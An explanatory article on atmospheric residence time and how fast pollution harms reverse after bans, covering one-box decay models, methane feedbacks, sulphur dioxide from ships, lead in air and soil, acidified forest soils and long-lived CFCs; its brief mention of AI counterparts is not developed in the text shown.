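# Atmospheric residence time and the speed at which pollution harms reverse, with its counterparts for AI models, outputs and effects

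## What residence time means and how it sets the pace of recovery

The residence time of a pollutant is the average time it spends in the air between its release and its removal. It is a matter of days for sulphur dioxide from a coal plant, and roughly half a century to a century for the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators. A ban affects only emissions, so whatever is already in the air stays there until rain, sunlight and chemical reactions remove it. Even if industry fully complies with two equally strict bans, the air may therefore clear in about a week after one and take more than a century after the other. Researchers who study failures of AI systems also ask how long the effects last after the source is shut off.

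### The one-box model

The simplest account treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. The burden, B, is the total amount of the substance in the box at a given moment, say in tonnes. Emissions, E, add to the burden in tonnes per year. Sinks reduce it, a sink being any process that removes the substance, such as rain, sunlight or uptake by the ocean. The model then makes one substantial assumption, which is that the sinks remove a fixed fraction of whatever is there. Twice the burden means twice the removal. Write that fraction as 1/τ per year, and the burden changes at the rate

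dB/dt = E − B/τ

The residence time, τ (tau), is the burden divided by the rate of removal, so tonnes divided by tonnes per year give years. *Atmospheric Lifetimes and Time-Scales* (2001), from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines "lifetime" the same way. Where several sinks work at once, their removal rates add. If rain alone would give a gas a residence time of 10 days, and sunlight alone would do the same, the two together give it 5 days.

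With constant emissions, the burden grows until removal matches emissions, when B = Eτ. Suppose two factories each emit 1,000 tonnes a year of a different gas, one with a residence time of 10 days and the other 52 years. The first gas's burden settles at about 27 tonnes. The second's settles at 52,000 tonnes, but takes more than 150 years to get within 5% of that. Atmospheric chemists also use this relation to estimate emissions from a measured burden. In *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*, Tuffnell, Western and colleagues (2025) found that two little-studied CFCs have much shorter lifetimes than chemists had believed. Emissions of both must therefore be higher than earlier estimates to account for the amounts in the air.

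Now let emissions stop completely. The equation shrinks to dB/dt = −B/τ, and its solution is exponential decay from the starting burden B₀:

B(t) = B₀ exp(−t/τ)

After one residence time about 37% of the burden is left (the fraction 1/e), after two 14%, after three 5%.

The assumption that a fixed fraction of a gas leaves the air in each period is exact for radon, as the IPCC notes, because radon decays at the same rate everywhere. It is nearly exact for most greenhouse gases, because they last for years and the lower atmosphere mixes within months. It fails for nitrogen oxides, which last less than a day near the ground and more than five days several kilometres up. A tonne from an aircraft therefore produces a larger burden than a tonne from a car, and nitrogen oxides have no single residence time. Removal can also vary between day and night, but Schwartz (1979), in *Residence times in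 reservoirs under non-steady-state conditions*, modelled strong daily swings in the removal of sulphur dioxide and found that the burden barely varied unless well over half the gas left the air every day.

### Three results for a ban

The time needed to reach a safe level comes straight out of the decay formula. Call the safe burden B*, set B(t) equal to it and solve for t:

t = τ ln(B₀/B*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% fall, the ratio B₀/B* is 10, its logarithm is 2.3, and the wait is 2.3 residence times. The table gives the wait after emissions stop completely for three values of τ. The two longer values match the residence times of the two most widely used CFCs.

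| Fall in burden | Wait in units of τ | τ = 10 days | τ = 52 years | τ = 102 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 7 days | 36 years | 71 years |
| 90% | 2.3 | 23 days | 120 years | 235 years |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 days | 239 years | 470 years |

Recovery time is proportional to residence time, τ, but depends only logarithmically on the starting burden and the safe level. Making the safe level ten times stricter adds 2.3τ. If regulators delay while the burden doubles, recovery takes 0.69τ longer, which is a week for the short-lived gas and 36 years for the gas with τ = 52 years.

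Ozone scientists do this kind of calculation to forecast the recovery of the ozone layer. They use equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), a weighted sum of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone, and their B* is its level before 1980. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, the expected date of return to that level moved from 2049 in the 2006 international assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one. Part of that delay came from researchers revising the lifetimes of the gases and their estimates of past emissions, not from changes in the atmosphere.

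Few bans stop everything, and an incomplete one can fail outright. If emissions fall to a remaining rate E₁, the burden heads for E₁τ and not for zero:

B(t) = E₁τ + (B₀ − E₁τ) exp(−t/τ)

If E₁τ is at least as large as B*, the burden never falls to the safe level. For a gas that had reached its steady state before the ban, τ cancels out of this condition, so an 80% cut in emissions can never produce a 90% fall in burden, whether the gas lasts ten days or a hundred years. A 95% cut eventually produces that fall, but it takes 2.9τ, compared with 2.3τ for a complete stop. At τ = 52 years, that means waiting 153 years instead of 120.

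Long-lived gases pose a further difficulty because they have usually not reached a steady state when the ban takes effect. After 50 years of operation, the second factory's gas has built up to about 32,000 tonnes, well short of the eventual 52,000. A 30% cut in emissions lowers the eventual level to 36,400 tonnes, which is still more than the air holds, so the burden keeps rising. The same cut at the first factory lowers the burden by 30% within weeks.

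Industry still emits some ozone-depleting substances. Treaties allow some of them to be used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, on the expectation that very little escapes. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% of production typically escapes, compared with 0.5% in the reference case. If emissions continue at that higher rate, they project that the ozone layer at middle latitudes will recover 7 years later (range 6 to 11).

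The remaining result concerns the damage still to come. Committed exposure is the exposure that follows after emissions have stopped, added up over all future time. In the one-box model it is the area under the decay curve:

∫₀^∞ B₀ exp(−t/τ) dt = B₀τ

Committed exposure is measured in tonne-years, and one tonne-year is one tonne in the air for one year. Schwartz used the same kind of sum and called it a "committed burden", a term he took from the Stockholm meteorologist Henning Rodhe. For a gas in steady state, B₀ equals Eτ, so the committed exposure is Eτ² and rises with the square of the residence time. The first factory leaves about 0.75 tonne-years when it closes. The second leaves 2.7 million if it has run long enough to reach steady state. The two factories emitted the same amount each year, and the residence times of their emissions differ by a factor of about 1,900, but their committed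 exposures differ by a factor of 3.6 million.

### Residence time and mean age

Several quantities are easy to confuse with residence time. *A note on the concepts of age distribution and transit time* (Bolin and Rodhe, 1973) defines the turn-over time, τ, as the amount in a reservoir divided by the flow through it. It defines the residence time, or average transit time, as the average age of material when it leaves. In a steady state these two are equal. The mean age is a different quantity, the average time since arrival of the material still in the reservoir.

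Their example is Sweden, where a newborn could then expect to live about 70 years, while the average age of the population was about 35. Mean age is lower than residence time whenever few members leave soon after arriving. This was also true of debris that nuclear tests threw high into the stratosphere, because it had to sink a long way before it could leave. Sulphur dioxide in a city shows the opposite pattern. Other pollutants oxidise much of it close to the chimney, but the part that escapes into cleaner air lasts longer, so the average molecule in the air is older than the average molecule at its removal.

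The two times are equal if every molecule has the same chance of removal at every moment, regardless of how long it has been there. This is the one-box assumption, under which all of these definitions give τ.

When mean age and residence time differ, the ages determine recovery. If emissions into a steady-state reservoir continue for another ten years, the mix of ages stays the same, and everything then older than ten years was already there at the start. A ban at the start would have kept out the newer material and left only this older part. So the share of the burden left ten years after a ban equals the share that was more than ten years old when the ban began. The committed exposure is therefore, strictly, the burden times the mean age, and B₀τ is the special case in which mean age and residence time are equal.

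The error from using the simple rule of 2.3τ can be large. Bolin and Rodhe plotted a reservoir in which half the material leaves by a fast route, with a time constant of 0.25, and half by a slow one, with a time constant of 2.5. If the unit is years, the residence time is 1.4 years and the mean age is 2.3 years. The rule predicts a 90% fall about 3.2 years after a ban, but the fall actually takes 5.5 years, because most of the material in the air at the time of the ban is the half that leaves slowly. Carbon dioxide is the extreme case. RealClimate (2021), a website run by climate scientists, estimates that some 15% of an addition would still be in the air thousands of years later.

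### Adjustment time and the case of methane

The adjustment time is the time an added amount takes to decay to 1/e, about 37%, of its initial size. In the one-box model it equals τ, but it differs from τ when a gas alters its own sink, as methane does. Methane's main sink is the hydroxyl radical, a highly reactive molecule that forms in sunlit air. The reaction that destroys methane also uses up hydroxyl, so more methane means less hydroxyl and slower removal of all the methane in the air.

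Atmospheric chemists noticed the effect by accident. Prather (2007), in *Lifetimes and time scales in atmospheric chemistry*, recounts that Don Fisher reported in 1993 that a pulse of methane in his computer model decayed more slowly than expected. The lifetime of methane in the model was about 8 years, but the pulse took about 12 to fall to 1/e of its initial size, and making the pulse smaller did not speed up its decay. Prather reproduced the result with three equations, for methane, carbon monoxide and hydroxyl. In his version methane has a lifetime of 9.6 years, but almost all of an addition decays with a time scale of 13.6 years. The added molecules themselves disappear at the ordinary rate. But because the addition leaves less hydroxyl to destroy the rest of the methane, the rest increases, and the total excess falls more slowly than the number of added molecules.

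A little algebra gives the size of the effect. Let s be the percentage by which the residence time lengthens when the burden grows by 1%. A small addition ΔB then raises the removal rate by only (1 − s)ΔB/τ, so that

adjustment time = τ/(1 − s)

When s = 0, the two times are equal. For methane, the IPCC's 2021 assessment gives an adjustment time, which it calls a perturbation lifetime, of 11.8 ± 1.8 years. A common figure for the residence time is 9.1 ± 0.9 years, a 2012 result from Prather and colleagues cited in Climateer's blog post *It Took Me 6 Months, But I Finally Understand Methane Lifetimes*. The ratio is about 1.3, which makes s about 0.23. The published methane "lifetimes" mentioned in the post range from 6 to 15 years, partly because some sources give one of the two times without specifying which.

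Because of this feedback, the methane burden takes longer to adjust to a modest, permanent cut in emissions, approaching its new level over 11.8 years rather than 9.1, but it also falls by a larger percentage than emissions do. A 10% cut eventually lowers the burden by about 13%. If emissions stopped completely, methane would start to fall at the pace that 9.1 years implies, then faster as hydroxyl recovered. Nitrous oxide has the opposite feedback, because it speeds up its own destruction. Prather and Holmes (2013), in *A perspective on time*, put its adjustment time at about 0.92 of its residence time.

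### From source to burden to harm

A factory makes a substance, some of it escapes into the air and builds up there, and the accumulated amount, called the burden, does harm. Residence time determines only how fast the burden falls once emissions have stopped. Emissions may continue for decades after a ban on production if the substance remains in equipment that leaks. The harm also doesn't necessarily change at the same rate as the burden.

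Ozone recovers more slowly after cuts in methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, than the gas's residence time suggests. That residence time is 1.75 years in Prather's model, and negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, wrongly reasoned that cuts would bring ozone back within a few years. The gas first has to rise into the stratosphere and break down there into the reactive bromine that attacks ozone. At an altitude of 20 kilometres, this bromine peaks about six years after the release and then declines with a time constant of 4.5 years. The total effect is still what the negotiators assumed, because the area under this slow bromine curve equals the area under the fast curve they had in mind. Prather and Holmes prove that, for small releases in general, the steady-state lifetime gives the exact sum of the effects, though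 it may not help predict when they occur.

Harm also varies for reasons unrelated to the burden. The gases that open the Antarctic ozone hole last so long that their burden can fall by only a percent or two from one year to the next. Yet the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. Its missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). A year later the hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the United States' atmospheric agency, attributes the greater loss to weather, because an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, prolonged the destruction. The fall in the burden since its peak in 2000 still made a difference. Paul Newman, who has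 long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would otherwise have opened a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger. Comparing only these two years would hide the recovery and wrongly suggest that the treaty had stopped working.

The pace of recovery also depends on whether a pollutant is destroyed or moved elsewhere. Sunlight in the stratosphere breaks CFC molecules apart, but rain only moves lead from the air into soil and water, where it has a second, much longer residence time.

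## Sulphur dioxide and lead: days or weeks in the air, decades or longer in soil and water

Rain and contact with leaves, soil and water remove sulphur dioxide and lead from the air within days or weeks. But in soil and lakes, these pollutants or the damage they cause can last for decades or centuries after the air is clean.

### How sulphur dioxide leaves the air

Power stations and ships emit sulphur dioxide because the coal and oil they burn contain sulphur. Some of the gas leaves the air by dry deposition, dissolving in or sticking to leaves, damp soil and the sea without rain. Rain washes out some more, and the rest oxidises. In sunlit air, the hydroxyl radical, which also destroys methane, turns sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid over a week or two. Inside a cloud droplet, hydrogen peroxide or ozone can do the same within hours or even minutes, so the speed of that route depends mostly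 on how soon the air passes through a cloud.

Removal rates add, so the fast routes largely determine the residence time. Suppose that dry deposition alone would give a residence time of 3 days, clouds and rain together also 3 days, and the reaction in sunlit air 10 days. With all of them acting at once, the residence time would be 1.3 days, and without the slow reaction it would rise only to 1.5 days.

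Analysts estimate residence time from satellite measurements of how a plume fades downwind. In a 20 km/h wind, gas 400 km from the chimney left it 20 hours ago, so distance downwind gives the gas's age. Spreading dilutes a plume without removing any gas, so analysts add up the gas across the plume's width at each distance and fit a decay curve to the totals. If the total falls to 37% after 600 km at that wind speed, the residence time is 30 hours. In *Lifetimes and emissions of SO2 from point sources estimated from OMI*, Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2015) fit the whole plume at once as a function of position and wind speed. This gives them both an emission rate and a lifetime, which they note would be more accurately called a "decay time". Analysts using this kind of fit can mistake gas that has spread too thinly for the instrument to detect for gas that has left the air.

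How long sulphur dioxide stays in the air depends on the weather. In October 2016, stockpiles of sulphur burned for a week at the Al-Mishraq plant in Iraq. *The 2016 Al-Mishraq sulphur plant fire* (2016) estimates the fire's sulphur dioxide emissions from satellite measurements, using a 48-hour time constant for chemical decay chosen to suit that week's cloud cover. Its dispersion model also removes the gas by rain and dry deposition, so the full residence time must have been shorter than two days.

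Oxidation turns sulphur dioxide into sulphate, which stays in the air as tiny particles that harm lungs, reflect sunlight and make rain acid. Rain removes sulphate after about 5 days on average. If half the sulphur dioxide oxidises before it reaches the ground, the average sulphur atom spends about 4 days in the air, 1.3 of them as gas and the rest as sulphate. A month after the last emission, hardly any sulphur dioxide or sulphate would remain in the air.

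### The same sulphur in the stratosphere

These short times apply only to the lower atmosphere, where rain falls. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, it threw about 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide more than 20 km up, into the stratosphere. Over a month or so, the gas turned into fine sulphate particles. No rain falls at that height, and particles this fine hardly sink under their own weight, so they stayed up until the slow circulation of the stratosphere carried them back down. The sulphate declined with a time constant of about a year. The Earth's surface cooled by roughly half a degree in 1992 and warmed again over the next few years.

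The world's ships emitted about 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year before 2020, so Pinatubo released less than two years' worth. But a tonne of sulphate that stays in the air for a year produces as much exposure, in tonne-days, as 73 tonnes that stay for 5 days. The particles are chemically the same, so residence time depends on where a substance is as well as what it is, and a figure for sulphate is of little use without an altitude.

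### The 2020 shipping rule

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the maximum sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about 80%, or 8 million tonnes a year, according to *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (Smith, Henry and colleagues, 2026). This cut came almost at once. Regulators usually phase a pollutant out over many years, which makes it hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the policy and how much from the atmosphere.

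Sulphur dioxide has a residence time of 1.3 days, so emissions of 8 million tonnes a year keep only about 28,000 tonnes of the gas in the air. If those emissions stopped, that excess would fall by 99% in 6 days, and the sulphate made from it would take a little over three weeks to fall as far. By 2022 two research teams had reported from satellite images that ship tracks, the bright lines of cloud that form along a ship's exhaust, had become rarer. The pandemic also reduced shipping in 2020, but Smith and colleagues judge the drop in traffic small compared with the change in fuel.

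The lost sulphate had been cooling the planet. Its particles reflect some sunlight and seed cloud droplets, and clouds with more and smaller droplets reflect more light. Climate scientists measure the effect of losing it as radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Jordan and Henry, in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, calculated a forcing of 0.139 W/m² in 2024, most of it from changes in clouds. Most other recent models gave between 0.07 and 0.15 W/m².

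Smith and colleagues argue that these models give similar results because they share the same doubtful settings. A global climate model cannot resolve a single exhaust plume, so its builders prescribe how much of the sulphur comes out as ready-made particles and how large those particles are. Most recent models use 2.5% and a fairly large size, both from conventions of the early 2000s. Most particles measured behind ships are less than 90 nanometres across. Putting the same mass of sulphate into particles of about that size multiplies their number by 10 to 79. When Smith and colleagues made this change in their own model, the forcing rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31 W/m². When they also raised the share of ready-made particles to 10%, it reached 0.41 W/m².

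Satellite data support a higher figure but don't establish it precisely. An analysis by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation is large*, implies a cloud effect of 2.29 W/m² in a region of the north-east Pacific. The model of Smith and colleagues gives 0.13 W/m² there with its usual settings and 0.90 W/m² with its most extreme ones. The three cloudy regions that Zhang and colleagues studied cover about 4% of the globe, yet they alone would contribute 0.074 W/m² to the global average. If the true total is 0.1 W/m², that leaves little for the rest of the ocean. However, the higher estimates come from a preprint and a single climate model, and coarse models can exaggerate the effect of ships by spreading their exhaust too evenly. A total of 0.1 W/m² now looks more like the low end of the range than its centre.

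Whichever figure is right, the temperature has responded more slowly than the clouds because the ocean takes years to warm. Recent modelling studies put the extra warming at 0.04 to 0.14 °C by 2030, and Eco-Business' *How human-caused aerosols are ‘masking’ global warming* gives about 0.04 °C so far. According to the same article, China's much larger cut, of more than 70% of its sulphur dioxide emissions between 2006 and 2017, has added about 0.06 °C. The ships' sulphate left the air in weeks, as the one-box model predicts, but the resulting warming is still growing years later.

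### How long lead stays in the air

Lead from petrol enters the air as solid particles, and how long they stay there depends largely on their size. In still air, a particle 10 micrometres across, about the width of a fog droplet, falls a kilometre in four days. A particle of half a micrometre, which is more typical of car exhaust, would need about three years to fall the same distance. Much smaller particles are short-lived because they drift into one another or into surfaces and stick. Particles between about 0.1 and 1 micrometre therefore last longest, and they are removed mainly by rain. They stay up for about a week where it rains often and for several weeks in dry air.

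Researchers can measure this time with a natural radioactive form of lead. Radon gas seeps out of the ground and decays in the air to lead-210, which attaches itself to the same fine particles as pollution lead. Lead-210 decays in turn, slowly, to bismuth-210, whose atoms last 7.2 days on average. A fresh particle carries almost no bismuth-210, and the longer it stays in the air, the more builds up. Let R be the radioactivity of the bismuth divided by that of the lead. In a well-mixed box, bismuth atoms form at a rate equal to the activity of the lead, and they disappear both by decay and by falling to the ground with their particles, so

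R = τ/(τ + 7.2), which gives τ = 7.2 R/(1 − R)

with τ in days. If the bismuth is half as radioactive as the lead, the residence time is 7.2 days, and if the ratio is 0.6 it is 10.8 days. Air sampled near the ground usually gives 5 to 10 days. The main source of error is old dust. Soil particles already carry their full share of bismuth when the wind lifts them, so a dusty sample makes the residence time look longer than it is.

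Because lead stays in the air so briefly, its concentration there should track the amount of lead in petrol almost without delay, and for most of the phase-out it did. The figures below are in nanograms per cubic metre of air. The London figures come from Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite ‘90s ban*, and the others from *Isotopic signatures and source apportionment of Pb in ambient PM2.5*.

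| Place | Before or early in the phase-out | Later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,500 (1975) | 70 (1990) |
| London | 500–600 (early 1980s) | about 20 (2000), 8 (summer 2018) |
| Taipei | 700 (1991) | 2.6 (2015) |

These declines took 15 years or more because governments removed the lead from petrol in steps. In the UK, according to Chemistry World, petrol accounted for 74% of lead emissions in 1990 and 1% from 2000. Lead in London's air fell by only about half after 2000 and has not fallen since 2010, because something other than exhaust was by then supplying it.

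### Acidified soils and lakes

Ecologists have measured rain and stream water at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, since the 1960s. The rain's average pH rose from 4.2 in 1964–65 to 5.1 in 2016–17, according to a chapter on acid rain that Driscoll and Fakharaei edited for the forest's online book. The natural value is about 5.2. The pH scale is logarithmic, so the rain has lost about 97% of its excess acidity.

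The forest's reference stream has changed far less. Each year its pH rises by 0.008 units and its acid-neutralising capacity, the amount of acid the water can absorb, rises by 0.68 microequivalents per litre (µeq/L). For lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, Driscoll and Fakharaei class the effects of acidification as severe below 20 µeq/L, elevated up to 50 and moderate up to 100. At Hubbard Brook's pace, water that started at zero would take more than 70 years to reach 50.

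The delay comes mainly from the soil. Calcium and magnesium, which trees need, cling to soil particles and neutralise acid. For decades, sulphate and nitrate from acid rain carried these nutrients into streams faster than the rock could replace them. By one estimate, Hubbard Brook lost more than half its available calcium in 70 years. The lasting harm is therefore a shortage of nutrients rather than a leftover pollutant. Clean rain slows the loss, but only the weathering of minerals replaces the nutrients, and that takes a very long time where the rock is hard. Driscoll and Fakharaei cite model simulations suggesting that the soil will take several decades or centuries to recover, and they add that recovery hasn't started at Hubbard Brook.

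The soil also stored some of the pollution. Sulphur built up in organic matter while the rain was acid, and it now washes out as sulphate. In the south-eastern United States, which glaciers never scraped, old soils rich in iron and aluminium held so much sulphate that they protected the streams for years. Some catchments in Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia now release more sulphate than they receive. Lawrence and Ryan (2024), in *Widespread chemical dilution of streams continues*, found that stream water still held several times as much sulphate as rain did. Calcium was still leaching from the soil in 2022, although acid deposition had fallen nearly to pre-industrial levels.

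A stream can become less acid while the soil around it deteriorates. Bernhardt, Rosi and colleagues (2025), in *Forest recovery after deforestation is fueled by mineral weathering*, compared three neighbouring catchments at Hubbard Brook over six decades. The same rain fell on all three, but after foresters felled the trees on one of them in 1983–84, its stream became and stayed less acid than the others. Bernhardt and colleagues attribute this to the regrowing trees. Because the trees are short of phosphorus, they feed roots and microbes that break down minerals to get it, which also releases calcium that washes into the stream. Someone who monitored only the stream would conclude that this catchment had recovered best, although its land was still losing its capacity to neutralise acid.

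People can shorten the wait by replacing the lost calcium. In 1999 a helicopter spread more than 100,000 pounds of calcium silicate pellets over the neighbouring catchment, enough to replace what a century of acid rain had removed. The stream became less acidic, the calcium moved down into the soil over the following years, and the red spruce and sugar maple became healthier. The untreated catchment received the same rain, so the experiment is also good evidence that the lack of calcium, and not just the acid still arriving, was harming the trees.

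Animals take even longer to recover. Surveys of 1,469 Adirondack lakes in the 1980s found no fish in 346 of them. In 43 lakes monitored from 1984 to 2012, the average acid-neutralising capacity rose from 3 to 30 µeq/L. Yet *Response of fish assemblages to decreasing acid deposition in Adirondack Mountain lakes* (2016) reports no widespread recovery of brook trout or of fish communities, probably because the water had improved only recently and fish need time to return. Brook trout have since returned to several lakes, according to *Fish-assemblage and water-quality recovery with declining acidic deposition in Adirondack mountain streams* (2025). Averages can also hide short lethal episodes, when melting snow or heavy rain flushes acid and toxic aluminium out of the soil within hours. Such episodes still kill a moderate to high share of brook trout in the Adirondacks' Buck Creek, according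 to USGS's *Adirondack Long-Term Stream and Soil Monitoring*.

### Lead in soil and its return to the air

Lead binds tightly to clay and organic matter and hardly dissolves, so most of what falls on undisturbed ground stays in the top few centimetres. In Australia, lead in the air peaked around 1975, stayed high until about 1990 and then fell rapidly until 2002, when the use of leaded petrol ended. Lead in urban soil rose throughout and reached its maximum in 2002, according to *A Temporal Association between Accumulated Petrol (Gasoline) Lead Emissions and Motor Neuron*. Soil lead kept rising because it reflected total emissions since the 1930s, some 240,000 tonnes, while lead in the air reflected only those of the past few weeks. The same paper puts the half-life of lead in soil at about 700 years.

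In New Orleans, by contrast, the median lead level in soil fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram in about 15 years, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, which draws on some 5,400 samples from across the city. Lead in residents' blood fell at the same time. The drop in soil lead corresponds to a half-life of about 17 years. This need not contradict the 700-year figure, which describes how long geological processes take to bury or remove lead from undisturbed ground. In a city, people dig, build and bring in fresh soil. This lowers the amount of lead at the surface, which matters most for children playing in a yard, even if the lead has only moved deeper or somewhere else.

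The remaining problem is large even at the faster pace. In 2024 the United States Environmental Protection Agency lowered its screening level for lead in residential soil from 400 to 200 parts per million (ppm). A yard at 400 ppm would take 17 years to reach 200 at the New Orleans pace and seven centuries at the Australian one. A team led by Gabriel Filippelli of Indiana University estimated in 2024 that about one household in four exceeds the new level, and that nearly 40% exceed the stricter level of 100 ppm for homes with several sources of exposure. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Study Finds 1 In 4 US Residential Yards Exceeds New EPA Lead* puts the number of affected households at roughly 29 million. This lead came from old paint and industry as well as petrol. The national shares are uncertain because the study used a map to which residents can contribute their own samples,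 and people who suspect a problem may be more likely to test.

Wind and traffic lift some of this lead back into the air. Resongles and colleagues (2021), in *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited*, tried to find out how much of London's air lead comes from old petrol. They took 18 samples of airborne particles at street level on Marylebone Road in 2018, and 20 on a 24-metre-high roof in South Kensington between 2014 and 2018. The method relies on the fact that lead from different ores contains different proportions of the isotopes lead-206 and lead-207. The lead in British petrol had an unusually low ratio of the two, 1.067 on average, whereas industrial lead had 1.143 to 1.155, according to Monna, Lancelot and colleagues, in *Pb isotopic composition of airborne particulate material*. If air contains a mixture of petrol lead and other lead, its ratio must lie between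 theirs, and to a good approximation

petrol share = (R_other − R_air)/(R_other − R_petrol)

Resongles and colleagues estimated that petrol accounted for 32 ± 10% to 43 ± 9% of the lead in the air, depending on the assumptions. The lead isotopes in the air also matched those in road dust and topsoil, which suggests that the lead got back into the air from dust and soil.

The method's weak point is the choice of R_other, the isotope ratio assumed for lead from sources other than petrol. *Isotopic signatures suggest important contributions from recycled gasoline* reports ratios between 1.1137 and 1.1364 in particles collected at two London roadsides in 2010. From these measurements, the formula gives petrol shares of 15% to 43% if the other lead is industrial, with a ratio of 1.149, and 39% to 59% if it is natural, with a ratio of about 1.18. Resongles and colleagues acknowledge that the signatures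 of different human sources increasingly overlap.

A larger survey reached the opposite conclusion. In *Lead Isotope Ratio Measurements for Source Identification*, Braysher, Cheong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 200 samples from 23 sites across the UK and found little evidence of leftover petrol lead in urban air. Lead from only one rural site clearly resembled that in leaded petrol, and the site lies near an airfield where small aircraft still burn such fuel. Yet their isotope ratios, converted to the same form, run from about 1.10 to 1.16, a range that includes the London values, so the dispute is mostly over interpretation. Braysher and colleagues attribute the lead at roadside sites to present-day traffic, but the dust that traffic stirs up may contain old petrol lead. Their instrument also had errors of around 1%, compared with at most about 0.1% for the type that isotope studies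 often use, and the whole gap between petrol and industrial lead is under 8%.

Evidence that doesn't depend on isotopes suggests that soil contributes lead to the air, though not necessarily lead from petrol. Lead absorbs X-rays differently depending on its chemical form, and *Urban Airborne Lead* reports that much of the lead in the air of El Paso, Texas, was bound to humus, the decayed plant matter in soil. It concludes that contaminated soil was the main source and may set a practical lower limit for lead in many cities' air, but it had only 20 samples, all from El Paso. *Use of lead-210 as a novel tracer for lead (Pb) sources* (Yang and Appleby, 2016) applies a radioactive isotope to the question in London's Richmond Park. Fresh fallout contains about ten times as much lead-210 per milligram of lead as the park's soil, which holds much more old lead. From the ratio in mosses, the paper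 estimates that only about a fifth of their lead came directly from the atmosphere.

It seems safe to say that soil supplies some of the lead in city air, and that nobody yet knows how much of it came from petrol. Even the higher estimate, that 32% to 43% of London's 8 nanograms per cubic metre comes from old petrol, amounts to only about 3 nanograms, or half a percent of the total in the early 1980s.

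### The slowest reservoir that still does harm

When soil returns lead to the air, the air can no longer recover at its own pace. Suppose wind and traffic lift a small fraction r of the soil's lead, S, each year. Once all other sources have stopped, the air settles within weeks at a burden of

B = rτS

where τ is the short residence time in the air. From then on B falls only as fast as S does, so its half-life is that of the soil, whether 17 years or 700. If rτS is already below the safe level, though, the slow part doesn't matter for the air, which has recovered by that standard within weeks. London's air meets the legal limit for lead, so the answer there depends on the standard. Scientists have found no safe level of exposure to lead, and by that stricter measure the soil still delays recovery.

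More generally, each reservoir that holds more than its safe level takes a time τ ln(B₀/B*) to fall to that level, and full recovery takes as long as the slowest reservoir. The safe level has to be defined for a particular harm, and different harms from one pollutant can depend on different reservoirs. At Hubbard Brook, red spruce suffered largely because acid mist washed calcium out of its needles, which then froze in winter. The spruce recovered as the mist became less acid and winters became milder. Sugar maple, which suffered because the soil had lost its calcium, has not recovered.

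Water and soil sometimes recover more quickly. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that lead in the surface water of the North Atlantic fell from more than 150 picomoles per kilogram in the 1970s to between 20 and 40 after leaded petrol was phased out. Sinking particles carry lead into deeper water. Nolan (2025), in *UAlbany Study Shows 90 Percent Metal Pollution Drop in Adirondack Surface Waters*, reports that lakes in the Adirondacks have almost fully recovered from metal pollution. Fish have been slow to return there, so a lake can be clean by one measure and still damaged by another. The neurological damage that lead causes is irreversible, even after the lead has gone.

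By the same rule, once emissions have nearly stopped, treating the slow reservoir directly helps more than cutting emissions further. Calcium pellets did this at Hubbard Brook, and in New Orleans clean soil laid over contaminated ground lowered the lead in children's blood. Filippelli calls lead "the most easily solvable problem that we have" because people know where it is and how to avoid it. Acidified forest soil is harder to treat on a large scale, and in the meantime it offers less protection than it once did. Charles Driscoll, who co-wrote the study of the three catchments, warns in Cary Institute's *Forests recovering from acid rain mine rocks for nutrients* that the loss of calcium leaves these forests extremely vulnerable to any new acid. If sulphur emissions rose again, the rain would turn acid within days and fall on soil with less than half the available calcium it had before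 the pollution began.

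## Why CFCs stay in the air for decades

CFCs stay in the air for decades because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. Sulphur dioxide and lead, by contrast, leave the air within weeks and do their most lasting damage in soil and water. A molecule of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, lasts about 52 years on average. A molecule of CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in fridges and car air conditioners, lasts about 102 years.

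### Why rain and hydroxyl don't remove CFCs

CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. Hydroxyl, the radical that destroys methane, attacks many gases by pulling off a hydrogen atom, but CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Ultraviolet light can break the bond between carbon and chlorine, but mostly at wavelengths below about 230 nanometres. Oxygen and ozone higher up absorb nearly all of that light before it reaches the lower atmosphere, so the ozone layer protects CFCs, which later deplete it. Engineers chose CFCs because they are so unreactive that they don't burn, corrode pipes or poison people.

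Replacing one atom can greatly change how long a molecule stays in the air. Chloroform consists of one carbon atom, three chlorine atoms and one hydrogen atom, and CFC-11 has a fluorine atom in place of the hydrogen. Chloroform has a lifetime of 149 days, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the latest complete edition of the international assessment. CFC-11 lasts nearly 130 times as long. Chemical companies later shortened lifetimes by including hydrogen in the first replacements for CFCs, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). The most common HCFC lasts about 12 years.

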